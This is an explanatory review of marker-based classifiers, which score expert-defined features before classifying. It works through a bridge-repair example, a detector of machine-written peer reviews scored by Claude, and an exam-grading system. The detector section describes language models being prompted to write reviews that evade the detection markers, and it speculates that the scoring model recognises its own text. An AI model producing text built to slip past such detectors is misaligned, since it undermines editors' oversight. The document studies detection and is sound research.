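# Classifiers built on a few expert-defined marker scores: accuracy, validity and human decisions

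## How a marker-based classifier works and what is claimed for it

A marker-based classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into categories in two steps. It first scores each case on a short list of features that experts have defined in advance, then works out the category from those scores alone. Each of these features, called a marker, has a plain meaning and is something a professional could look for, such as a bone spur on an X-ray or a missing signature on a form. A marker score is a number or a yes/no value that records to what extent the marker is present in a case.

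Designers choose this arrangement so that people can oversee the classifier's decisions. A doctor or magistrate who receives only a verdict can do little except accept or reject it. If they also see the marker scores, they can find a wrong score, correct it and get a new verdict. The classifier may be less accurate as a result, because the second step ignores everything about the case that the markers don't record.

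The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that experts are good at picking out and coding the relevant facts but bad at combining them, so a simple formula should do the combining. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built the same split into neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained networks to predict human-named "concepts", their word for markers, and to derive the final answer only from those. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, review a commercial model, on sale since September 2026, that answers a developer's fixed questions with a probability for each permitted option. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that such questions, plus a rule that maps the answers to a decision, make up a concept bottleneck model.

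### The two steps

Write x for the raw input: the image, the text or the case file. A function g, the scorer, turns x into m marker scores. A function f, the classifier proper, turns those m scores into the label y. The whole model is

y = f(g(x)).

Almost anything that returns scores can serve as g, such as a person with a checklist, a trained network, a language model with a prompt, or a rule that counts phrases. Its m outputs form the marker layer, which is the only input f receives. An unrestricted model has no marker layer and computes y = h(x) directly from the raw input. A deep network produces many intermediate values, but none of them has to correspond to anything a professional would recognise.

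Builders sometimes relax the rule and also give f the raw input, which Koh and colleagues call a side channel. Correcting a single marker score may then not remove the error's effect on the answer, because f may still use the uncorrected version of the same fact from the raw input.

Suppose a highways department wants to know which of its bridges need urgent repair, and has photographs and inspection notes for each. Its engineers name three markers: cracking in load-bearing concrete, rust staining and blocked drainage. The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each marker's score by a weight, adds the results to a fixed number called the intercept to get z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weights are 3, 2 and 1, and the intercept is −3. For one bridge, the scorer returns 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. An engineer then checks the photograph, finds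 that most of the "crack" is the shadow of a cable, and lowers the cracking score to 0.3.

| | Weight | Original score | Contribution | Corrected score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracking | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Rust staining | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Blocked drainage | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Intercept | | | −3.0 | | −3.0 |
| Total z | | | 0.7 | | −1.1 |
| Probability of urgent repair | | | 0.67 | | 0.25 |

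A change like this, after which the classifier recomputes its answer, is called an intervention. If the department treats every bridge above 0.5 as urgent, it would no longer treat this one as urgent.

### What decoupling lets an expert do

Decoupling means building the scorer and the classifier separately, with the marker scores as the only link between them. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, make the usual argument for it, that the professionals who will use the system can understand the scores and so take part in the decision.

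In the bridge example, the engineer can also work out which scores are most useful to check. If the other scores stay the same, the verdict flips if the true cracking score is below 0.67 or the true rust score is below 0.05. No drainage score can flip it, because even a zero leaves z at 0.5. A quick look at the photograph of the concrete is therefore more useful for checking the verdict than a long inspection of the drains.

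She can also check the weights without looking at any photographs. A rise in the cracking score from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of urgent repair by e³, or about 20, while the same rise for drainage multiplies them by about 2.7. An engineer who has seen blocked drains ruin many bridges may think that ratio absurd, and can object to a specific number. Skirzyński and colleagues note that experts can also set constraints in advance, for instance that a sign of damage may never lower the predicted odds of repair.

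Gaps in the model are also easier to find. Rudin (2018) makes this point about courts in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If a transparent risk model leaves out the seriousness of the current offence, a judge can see that and allow for it. Our engineer can see that no marker covers traffic, so if she knows that a diversion will send lorries over the bridge from Monday, she knows that the 0.25 doesn't account for it.

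Finally, the department can change one part without changing the other. It can buy a better crack detector, or refit the weights after the repair budget changes. Văduva and colleagues supply two scorers for the same markers, a prompted language model and a set of counting rules for places without access to the model.

One part can be replaced without adjusting the other only if the scores keep the same meaning. Suppose a new detector ranks bridges by damage just as well as the old one but gives lower scores, so that it returns 0.6 where the old one returned 0.9. The total falls from 0.7 to −0.2, the probability falls from 0.67 to 0.45, and the bridge drops off the urgent list even though its condition hasn't changed. Koh and colleagues describe a related mismatch, in which a classifier trained on true marker values may do worse on a scorer's estimates because these have a different spread.

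### Explanations added afterwards

The main alternative to this design is to leave the unrestricted model as it is and explain it afterward. Usually, a developer trains a separate, simpler model to imitate the complicated one and shows users the imitation. Rudin objects that if the imitation always matched the original, the original would be unnecessary. The imitation must therefore differ in some cases, and a user who knows that it agrees nine times in ten cannot tell whether it agrees in the current case. It may also reach the same answers from different features, so that it misdescribes the original's calculation even when it predicts the output correctly.

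Heat maps have a different weakness. They highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, but don't show what the network does with those parts. Rudin prints two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look very similar.

A more careful method looks for named concepts in a trained network. The researcher trains a small extra model, called a probe, to predict "cracking" from the network's internal values. Koh and colleagues grant that a probe may find the concept, but it remains unclear how to alter the internal values to change only that concept. The engineer would learn that the network detects a crack but would have no number to set to 0.3.

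The second step of a marker-based classifier is a calculation that serves as its own explanation, so the question of fidelity arises only for the first step, g. When g is a deep network or a language model, its inner workings are as opaque as any unrestricted model's, and the expert can only compare its scores with the case. This is easy enough for cracks in concrete but a good deal harder for a marker such as "excessively diplomatic tone".

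### Why accuracy may suffer

Suppose that 100 bridges all have the scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Because f is a function of the scores, it must return the same answer for all of them. If 70 of the bridges need urgent repair and 30 do not, the best available answer is "urgent", which is wrong for 30 bridges. Different weights or a more elaborate f would not reduce this error, and neither would correcting the scores, which are already right. Across all bridges, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on these markers is the share of bridges that are in the minority among those with identical scores.

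An unrestricted model can do better if the raw input contains something that separates the 30 from the 70. For example, the harmless cracks might run along the beam and the dangerous ones across it, which the photographs would show but no marker records. If nothing in the photographs or notes separates them, the unrestricted model makes the same 30 mistakes. The accuracy lost by using markers therefore depends on how much of this extra information the raw input contains, which can't be determined from the marker scores.

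In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) model a simple rule that sorts applicants into cells by the values of a few features, ignores the rest, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. They prove that whenever a cell mixes people of different merit, some more complex rule selects at least as well at every admission rate and strictly better at some. Under their assumptions, the more complex rule also admits more people from the disadvantaged group. They give the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays, so that a student whose one great strength was the essay can no longer show it. Marker layers group cases by expert-chosen scores instead of raw features, but they average within groups in the same way.

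How much accuracy a classifier loses when a marker is missing from its list depends on how closely that marker is related to the recorded ones. The classifier loses little if the missing marker nearly always accompanies a recorded one, but it loses the marker's whole contribution if the marker varies independently. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the best accuracy attainable from the known concepts alone in an idealised linear setting. The formula has separate terms for the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the relations between them.

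### Why limited data can offset the loss

The argument from identical scores assumes that the better rule can be found, but in practice a developer has to learn it from a limited number of labelled cases. *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015) divides the resulting error into approximation error and estimation error. Approximation error is the error of the best classifier of the permitted kind. Estimation error is the additional error from fitting a classifier to a limited sample, including the sample's chance patterns. Restricting a model to features that people have picked can only raise approximation error, but it may reduce estimation error by more.

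Dawes's rule of thumb for linear formulas is that a developer needs some 15 to 20 observations per predictor before fitted weights beat equal weights on new cases. By this rule, a developer would need 45 to 60 bridges for three markers and 15,000 to 20,000 for a thousand measurements from each photograph. Few highways departments have that many bridges.

Koh and colleagues work out one case exactly. They compare a two-step linear regression, its halves trained separately, with a one-step regression from raw input to target, and ask how far each falls short of the best possible prediction when the training set is large. With m markers, d raw input variables, noise variance M in the markers and noise variance T in the target, the two-step shortfall divided by the one-step shortfall is at most

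((m/d) × T + M) / (T + M).

With 10 markers, 1,000 input variables and T = 1, fairly clean markers (M = 0.1) give a ratio of at most 0.1, so the marker layer removes at least nine tenths of the shortfall. If M = 10, the bound rises to about 0.91, and the guaranteed reduction is only about 9%. The marker layer helps most when the markers are few and cleanly measured. But the derivation assumes that the target depends on the input only through the markers, so it leaves out any loss from missing markers.

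Rudin goes further and calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Her later essay, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025), argues that when outcomes are noisy, many different models fit the data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. She limits the argument to noisy problems, which excludes tasks such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the input almost completely determines the label and very complex networks do best.

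Her position and the theorem about cells conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare rules when every applicant's true merit is known, and they accept that simpler models often predict better on new data. Rudin considers what can be learned from noisy records, especially tables whose columns are already meaningful. Marker scores form such a table, so her argument gives good reason to expect a simple f to do about as well as a complicated one, but much less reason to think that little information was lost in reducing the photograph to scores.

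### Three claims to test

Advocates of marker-based classifiers claim that the design loses little accuracy, that each score measures what its name describes, and that the scores help people make better decisions. Any one of these claims can be true of a system while the others are false.

To test the claim about accuracy, a researcher needs an unrestricted model trained on the same cases and a common yardstick. Three are standard:

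- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model labels correctly.
- The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the model wrongly labels positive.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Accuracy alone can mislead. If 5 bridges in 100 need urgent repair, a model that never flags a bridge is 95% accurate and has a false positive rate of zero, but its AUC is 0.5.

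Researchers test whether the scores mean what their names say partly by comparing them with the judgements of trained people. They also check that those people agree with one another, often using kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. Scores that match these judgements on average can still contain leakage, which is information that helps predict the label but is not part of the marker's stated meaning. Suppose the scorer, tuned to make the final answer correct, gives slightly higher drainage scores to bridges whose cracks run across the beam. The classifier can now separate some of the 30 from the 70, so accuracy rises. But the drainage score no longer measures only drainage, and an engineer who corrects it to the true value removes the information about cracks and may make the answer worse. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats leakage as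 a way for models with incomplete concept sets to keep their accuracy, so high accuracy can be a warning that the scores do not mean what their names say.

The design exists because of the claim about people, and there is a sound reason to hope that claim is true. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) observe in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* that experts often draw on information that an algorithm never received, and so can tell apart cases that "look the same" to it. An engineer who notices which way the cracks run can correctly classify some of the 30 bridges that no classifier using only those three markers could get right. But if she mistakes a real crack for a shadow, the same edit from 0.9 to 0.3 removes a dangerous bridge from the urgent list. She may also accept a wrong verdict because the three scores look plausible, which researchers call overreliance.

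So the test has to compare decisions made by people who see the marker scores, people who see only a prediction, and people who have no model. Simulations that feed true marker values into the classifier measure only how much a person who never misread a marker could gain.

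## Eight markers for spotting machine-written peer reviews

Journals and scientific conferences ask a few experts to review each submitted paper, and an editor uses their reviews to decide whether to accept it. Some reviewers now have a language model write their reviews, which many venues forbid or restrict. An editor who enforces such a rule must wrongly flag very few reviews, because each mistake means falsely accusing a colleague of misconduct. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had over 75,000 reviews in 2025, so a false positive rate of 0.1% could mean 75 wrongful accusations.

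Văduva and colleagues built a marker-based classifier for these editors. It gives them eight scores for a review's style and the probability that a machine wrote the review. They can compare the scores with the text before they accuse anyone.

### The markers and how the system scores them

Each marker score runs from 0 to 1, and the designers expected machine-written reviews to score higher on all eight.

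| Marker | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Standardized structure | The review follows a rigid template with labelled sections |
| Predictable criticism | Stock complaints, such as a call for "stronger baselines", replace points about the paper |
| Excessive balance | Praise accompanies every criticism |
| Linguistic homogeneity | Grammar, sentence length and tone hardly vary |
| Generic domain language | Broad phrases such as "novel approach" replace precise technical terms |
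| Conceptual feedback | The review cites no particular lines, pages, figures or tables |
| Absence of personal signals | The reviewer never writes "I think" or admits to being unsure |
| Repetition patterns | The same phrasing recurs across sections |

The scorer is Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. Its prompt contains a one-sentence definition of each marker and an instruction to return eight numbers without justifications. An editor who doubts a score of 0.8 for excessive balance therefore can't see which sentences led to it. Văduva and colleagues report no comparison between the model's scores and those of trained human readers, so we don't know how often an editor would agree with the model.

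The wording of the prompt made a large difference to the scores. In early experiments, Văduva and colleagues told the model that it was an expert in detecting AI-generated reviews. The model then gave scores of 0.85 to 0.95 to machine-written text and 0.10 to 0.20 to human text. They suspected that it was recognising its own writing, so they rewrote the prompt to describe a linguistic analyst, with no mention of detection.

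Self-recognition may not be the whole explanation, since Claude wrote only a quarter of the AI reviews in the final dataset and OpenAI's models wrote the rest. The model may have guessed who wrote each review and then chosen eight scores to fit the guess. Such scores would make the classifier look excellent, but all eight would reflect one guess, which is an extreme form of leakage. The neutral prompt makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because the model could infer the questions' purpose from their content.

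The system's fallback scorer applies counting rules instead. If s is the number of times that a review uses phrases from a list of 14 personal expressions, then

absence of personal signals = max(0, 1 − s/3).

A review with one "I think" scores 0.67, and a review with three or more such phrases scores 0. For linguistic homogeneity, the rule divides the standard deviation of the sentence lengths, σ, by their mean, μ:

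linguistic homogeneity = max(0, 1 − σ/μ).

Three sentences of 10, 20 and 30 words have a mean length of 20 words and a standard deviation of about 8.2, so they score 0.59. Three 20-word sentences score 1.

An editor can recalculate these scores by hand, which she can't do with the language model's. But the rules are crude, and they miss a personal remark if its words aren't on the list. When the language model is unavailable, the system automatically switches to the rules but keeps using the same classifier. A review without any page or figure references gets exactly 1.0 for conceptual feedback under the rules, whereas the language model gave even the most formulaic AI reviews an average of 0.84. This is the same problem as with the replaced crack detector, and Văduva and colleagues publish no results for the counting rules that would show how serious it is.

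### Where the reviews came from

The dataset contains 5,772 texts labelled human and 2,000 labelled AI. Half of the AI reviews come from *Gen-Review* (Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2025), which used models from OpenAI's GPT-4o family to review papers submitted between 2018 and 2025 to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The prompt asked for a summary followed by a main review, which partly explains these reviews' high scores for standardized structure.

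Văduva and colleagues produced the other 1,000 reviews by instructing Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 to write 500 each in a style that avoids the markers. They argue, reasonably, that a test without such reviews overstates how well a detector works.

The human texts come from PeerRead, which Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*. They date from 2016 and 2017, so no modern language model can have written them. But Văduva and colleagues count 5,458 reviews from ICLR 2017, which is too many. Kang and colleagues count 1,304 official ones, after setting aside authors' replies, public comments and the chairs' final decisions. *Deep Transfer Learning Based Peer Review Aggregation and Meta-review Generation* (2024) gives a total of 7,270 for the same conference. When Fytas, Rizos and Specia (2021) cleaned the files for *What Makes a Scientific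 Paper be Accepted for Publication?*, they found duplicates, empty entries and chairs' decisions stored as ordinary reviews.

The 4,154 surplus texts make up 72% of the human class and are probably a mixture of duplicates and non-reviews. An author's reply that thanks the reviewers and lists corrections differs in obvious ways from a machine-written review, whether a person or a machine wrote the reply. Including such texts makes the classifier's task easier than an editor's.

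Duplicates would make it easier still. The system can look up the five texts most similar to a given review, discarding exact copies. In a trial, this lookup returned an average of five texts for AI reviews but only 3.5 for human reviews. Exact copies among the human reviews would explain the difference. If those copies stayed in the data, the random split will have put some in both the training set and the test set, so the classifier was tested partly on texts it had been trained on.

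The two classes also differ in length and in the age of the papers they discuss. Most human texts run to 100 to 300 words and most AI reviews to 500 to 800, but the scorer receives only the first 3,000 characters, or about 500 words, so it scores most human texts in full and many AI reviews without their endings. Because the AI reviews discuss later papers, any change in reviewing customs since 2017 looks like a difference between people and machines. For example, if a conference now asks reviewers to use headed sections, human reviews will also get higher structure scores.

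### Why the simple classifier lost

Văduva and colleagues trained four classifiers on the marker scores of 70% of the texts and tested them on the other 2,332. One was a logistic regression, the weighted sum from the bridge example. The other three were ensembles, which combine a hundred or more decision trees. A decision tree classifies a text through a series of threshold tests, such as whether its repetition score exceeds 0.3. A random forest averages trees trained on different random samples of the data, while XGBoost and LightGBM add trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees.

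| Classifier | Accuracy | AUC | Human texts flagged as AI (of 1,732) | AI reviews missed (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99.61% | 0.9996 | 4 (0.23%) | 5 |
| Random forest | 99.61% | 0.9997 | 3 (0.17%) | 6 |
| LightGBM | 99.61% | 0.9997 | 3 (0.17%) | 6 |
| Logistic regression | 89.97% | 0.9584 | 211 (12.18%) | 23 |

More than a quarter of the texts that the logistic regression flagged were written by humans, so it is too unreliable to justify accusing anyone. The ensembles look far safer, but three false alarms are too few to estimate their false-alarm rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be between about 0.04% and 0.5%, or roughly 30 to 380 wrongly flagged reviews out of 75,000 written by humans.

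The average marker scores show why a weighted sum did so badly.

| Marker | Human | Ordinary AI | Evasive, Claude | Evasive, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized structure | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Predictable criticism | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Excessive balance | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Linguistic homogeneity | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Generic domain language | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
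| Conceptual feedback | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Absence of personal signals | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Repetition patterns | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Claude's evasive reviews score below the human average on all eight markers, and GPT's on seven. (Claude scored its own reviews and its competitor's almost identically, which is some evidence that the neutral prompt stopped it from treating its own text differently.) On absence of personal signals, human reviews score 0.41, far below ordinary AI reviews and far above evasive ones. Separating human reviews from both kinds therefore takes two cut-offs, one high and one low, which a decision tree can apply.

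Logistic regression could use all eight markers together, and it caught most of the evasive reviews, but it almost certainly gave at least one marker a negative weight, counting a machine-like trait as evidence of a human author. If every weight were positive, a typical evasive review would get a lower total than a typical human text. The model missed only 23 of the 600 AI reviews in the test set, though about 300 of them must have been evasive. The marker with the negative weight was probably linguistic homogeneity. The average balance score minus the average homogeneity score is −0.26 for human texts and between −0.06 and −0.01 for all three kinds of AI review, so a formula that counts uniform prose as a sign of a human author separates the groups quite well. If an editor had required that no machine-like trait count in a reviewer's favour, the model would have missed most evasive reviews.

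Limiting the second step to a weighted sum thus lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. The marker layer can have lowered it by at most 0.4 points on this test set, because XGBoost made only nine errors from the marker scores alone. The 9.6-point drop is hardly a counterexample to Rudin's claim about simple models, because that claim covers only noisy problems and Văduva and colleagues tried no other readable model. A small decision tree might have done much better than the weighted sum, and so might a sum of eight curves, one for each marker, that could each rise at both ends.

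### SHAP values in place of a readable formula

A hundred trees are too many for a person to follow, so the system explains each of their predictions afterwards with SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A feature's SHAP value is the part of a prediction attributed to that feature. To calculate it, we reveal the features one at a time and record how much the expected output changes when we reveal that feature. The change depends on which features we have already revealed, so we average it over all possible orders.

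Suppose a model uses only two markers, absence of personal signals and repetition, and its average output over all reviews is 0.26. For one review, the expected output is 0.60 if we know only the absence score, 0.40 if we know only the repetition score, and 0.95 if we know both. The absence score adds 0.34 when it comes first and 0.55 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.445. The repetition score adds 0.14 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.245. The two values add up to 0.69, the difference between the average output of 0.26 and this review's output of 0.95.

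For m markers, the SHAP value of marker j is

ψⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of markers that leaves out j, |S| is the number of markers in S, and v(S) is the expected output when we know only those markers. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive method has three properties at once: the values add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when its contribution to the model rises. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that this result leaves open how to calculate v(S), and that the choice matters. In our example, the expected output "if we know only the absence score" could be an average over all repetition scores, or only over those that usually accompany such an absence score. The two averages differ when the markers are correlated.

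The eight markers are strongly correlated. Repetition patterns and standardized structure correlate at 0.83, as do predictable criticism and generic domain language, and no pair falls below 0.41. Văduva and colleagues conclude that no two markers are redundant, although a correlation of 0.83 means two markers share about 69% of their variance. Some of the correlation comes from the mix of texts, since ordinary AI reviews score high on every marker and evasive ones score low on nearly every marker. Some may also arise because the language model gives all eight scores in one answer, so its overall assessment of the review could affect each score.

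This makes it hard to tell an editor which markers mattered most. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, when features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking of their importance can both reflect the model and stay the same after retraining. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that could flip when the same model was retrained with a different random seed. Văduva and colleagues' rankings also differ depending on the importance measure. By SHAP values, absence of personal signals comes first in all three ensembles and linguistic homogeneity second. By gain, a measure of how much each marker improves the trees' splits, repetition patterns come second in XGBoost with 29.4% of the total, and linguistic homogeneity has 2.4%. One reason to prefer SHAP here, given in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), is that the older importance measures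 for trees can rank a feature lower after its effect on the model has grown.

The direction of the effects is a more serious problem for oversight. Văduva and colleagues read their SHAP plots as evidence that high marker scores push a prediction towards "AI" and low scores towards "human", but this can't be true over the whole range. If a higher score could only raise the AI probability, a review with Claude's average evasive scores would get a lower probability than a text with average human scores, because all eight of its scores are lower. But the ensembles missed at most six AI reviews, so lower scores must raise the AI probability in some part of the range.

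An editor who trusts the markers' names could therefore make a prediction worse by correcting a score. Suppose she decides that the personal touches in an evasive review are hollow, and raises the absence score from 0.05 to 0.4. The AI probability should rise according to the marker's description, but it may well fall, because 0.4 is about the average for human-written reviews. The system that Văduva and colleagues describe gives her the scores and explanations of a marker-based classifier, but does not let her change a score and see a new prediction.

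### What the editor's report would contain

The editor receives a report with the predicted label, the probability that the review is AI-written and a confidence rating. The report also labels each marker score as low (up to 0.4), medium (up to 0.7) or high, and lists the five largest SHAP values and three similar texts from the dataset. A fixed rule combines the probability and the number of high marker scores into an overall verdict.

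| Verdict | AI probability | Marker scores above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong indicators | Above 0.8 | At least 3 |
| Moderate indicators | Above 0.6 | At least 2 |
| Weak indicators | Above 0.4 | Any number |
| Appears human-authored | Below 0.4 | Any number |

The average ordinary AI review has six markers above 0.7 and easily qualifies as "strong". The average evasive review has none, and its highest score is about 0.33. Even if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.99, the verdict is "weak". The editor would read that the review is AI-generated with high confidence, but also that all eight markers are low and the indicators are weak. The average human text looks more suspicious than the evasive review on the marker scale, with three medium grades.

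The rule sensibly aims to keep editors from accusing someone based on a score that no visible trait supports. If the classifier wrongly gave 0.99 to a human review with low marker scores, the rule would protect the reviewer. But an evasive review would have similar marker grades, so the editor couldn't use them to tell the two apart. Some evasive reviews may have higher marker scores than the average, and Văduva and colleagues don't report how many reviews received each verdict. Their 99.61% accuracy applies to the classifier's label, while the share of AI reviews that would reach "moderate" or "strong" could be little more than half.

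How editors would respond to such a report is unknown. Văduva and colleagues say their framework meets a need for "human-centered validation", but they describe no trial in which an editor used it.

### How classifiers that read the full text compare

Văduva and colleagues did not train an unrestricted model on their data, but other researchers have tested text classifiers on closely related reviews. Demetrio and colleagues ran Binoculars, a ready-made detector based on how predictable a text is to language models, on the whole Gen-Review collection. It caught every AI review and wrongly flagged six of roughly 32,700 human reviews from 2019 to 2022, a false positive rate of about 0.02%. These results cover only the ordinary half of the AI reviews.

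Saha and colleagues used human reviews from PeerRead and trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, on the raw text. When the test and training AI reviews came from the same generators, RoBERTa caught between 99.9% and 100% of the AI reviews and flagged no human ones. Shen and Wang (2026) likewise report a perfect separation of 320 ICLR reviews in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, though on the same reviews they used for training. Near-perfect accuracy is evidently common under these conditions, so the 99.61% is weak evidence that the eight markers are especially good.

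Reviews from a generator not seen in training are a harder test. Saha and colleagues also trained a classifier on 38 measurements of style, such as vocabulary variety and readability. When they left one model, Llama-3.1-70B, out of the training data, this classifier caught only 39% to 52% of its reviews, while RoBERTa still caught 86% to 92%. The 38 measurements are not expert markers, but they also reduce a review to a short list of numbers about its style. Văduva and colleagues used the same three generators in training and testing, and the same set of instructions for every evasive review. Their ensembles may have learned which marker scores those instructions tend to produce, in which case they could miss reviews written in a different evasive style.

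Many reviews are also partly human and partly machine-made. Some venues let reviewers polish their prose with a language model as long as the ideas are their own. Saha and colleagues found that two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of such reviews as AI. Markers might help here, since polishing should make sentences more uniform but leave references to particular figures in place, and an editor could see that pattern in the scores. This is a guess, because Văduva and colleagues included no polished reviews. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a detector that uses the claims a review makes, which none of the eight markers cover. Different language models tend to raise similar points about the same paper, while human reviewers raise more varied ones. The detector wrongly flagged fewer than 3.5% of human reviews that a language model had refined.

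Văduva and colleagues conclude that efforts to detect machine authorship may prove "ultimately ineffective at scale", and suggest that editors judge whether a review engages with the paper, whoever wrote it. Several of their markers would help with this, because a review full of stock complaints is unhelpful from any author. But the typical evasive review scores as more specific than the typical human one, and no marker measures whether the figures a review cites support its criticism.

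## Short written answers: checking a language model's marker scores against human raters

*Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) presents AnalyticScore, a system for grading exam answers of one to five sentences, and compares its scores with human readers' judgements, which Văduva and colleagues did not do for their scorer. AnalyticScore records which of about 15 statements a student's answer contains, then works out the grade from that record alone. A teacher who doubts a grade can check each entry against the answer.

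### Four principles and three phases

Kim and colleagues began with what test takers, test developers and users of test results need from an explanation, and derived four principles:

- Faithful: the explanation describes the calculation that produced the grade. A language model's written rationale fails this test, because the model may have reached its answer in some other way.
- Grounded: the features are things that a person can understand and point to in the student's work.
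- Traceable: each step is a well-defined piece of reasoning from stated inputs.
- Interchangeable: a person can take over any step and replace its output.

In the first phase, OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 reads a thousand student answers to a question, without their grades, and lists 15 short statements that many students make and that distinguish some answers from others. Each statement must make a single claim, so "A, because B" becomes two entries. These statements are the markers, whereas the other systems in this field start from an expert's list. Test developers could edit the model's list, but Kim and colleagues report no such review. Some statements may be false, since common mistakes also distinguish answers.

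In the second phase, a language model scores one answer against one statement at a time by choosing a label: 2 if the answer directly paraphrases the statement, 1 if it paraphrases only the main parts, and 0 otherwise. The system repeats the question until one label has three votes. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the scorer, and also a cheaper one, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained on labels from OpenAI's o4-mini.

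The third phase is an ordinal logistic regression, a weighted sum with several cut-offs. Every statement has three weights, one for each label. The system adds up the weights that apply and compares the total with the cut-offs between grades. One exam question asks how pandas and koalas are similar and how both differ from pythons. With invented weights, three of its statements might look like this:

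| Statement | Absent (0) | Partial (1) | Direct (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas eat almost nothing but bamboo | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Koalas eat almost nothing but eucalyptus | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Pythons are generalists | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Suppose a total of at least 1.0 earns one point and at least 2.5 earns two. An answer labeled as directly making the first two statements but not the third has a total of 2.2 and gets one point. If a teacher notices that the student did write "pythons are genralists", she can change the third label to 2, which raises the total to 3.7 and gives the student two points.

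But she should look at the weights first. Each label has its own weight, so a partial paraphrase could score higher than a direct one.

### How kappa corrects for chance

Suppose two raters each mark a feature as present in 90 of 100 answers. If they did so at random, they would agree on "present" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and on "absent" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% in total. Kappa compares the observed agreement with this figure:

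κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the raters agree on 80 answers, kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. Given these totals, both raters must have marked all 80 of those answers "present", so they never agreed that the feature was absent. If each rater had marked the feature in only 50 answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

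Grades usually have more than two levels, and a disagreement of one level matters less than a disagreement of two. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) allows for this. As *Get It Scored Using AutoSAS* (2020) sets out, a disagreement between levels i and j on a scale of N levels has the weight

w = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²,

and QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the total observed weight to the total expected by chance.

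For example, two raters might each give 40 zeros, 20 ones and 40 twos to the same 100 answers and disagree on 20 of them. Ordinary kappa is 0.69 whether they differ by one level or two. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) gives a one-level difference a weight of 0.25 and a two-level difference a weight of 1. By chance, the raters would differ by one level on 32% of answers and by two levels on another 32%, for an average weight of 0.40. If all 20 disagreements are by one level, the observed average weight is 0.05 and QWK is 0.88. If all 20 are by two levels, the observed average is 0.20 and QWK is 0.50.

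### Accuracy on the ten exam questions

Kim and colleagues tested AnalyticScore on ASAP-SAS, a public collection of American schoolchildren's answers to ten questions: five on science, three on informational texts and two on literature. Each question has about 1,300 to 1,800 graded answers for training and 300 to 600 for testing. Two people graded each answer on a scale of three or four levels.

| Average QWK | All ten | Science | Informational texts | Literature |
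|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human graders | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on full answers, with the grading rubric | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| AnalyticScore, GPT-4.1 mini as scorer | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| AnalyticScore, trained Llama as scorer | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 prompted with the rubric and graded examples | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

On average, AnalyticScore came within 0.06 of the best unrestricted model. That model had the official rubric, which AnalyticScore did not, and its average fell to 0.76 without the rubric. The gap varied widely by question, with AnalyticScore 0.06 ahead on question 2 and 0.18 behind on question 4.

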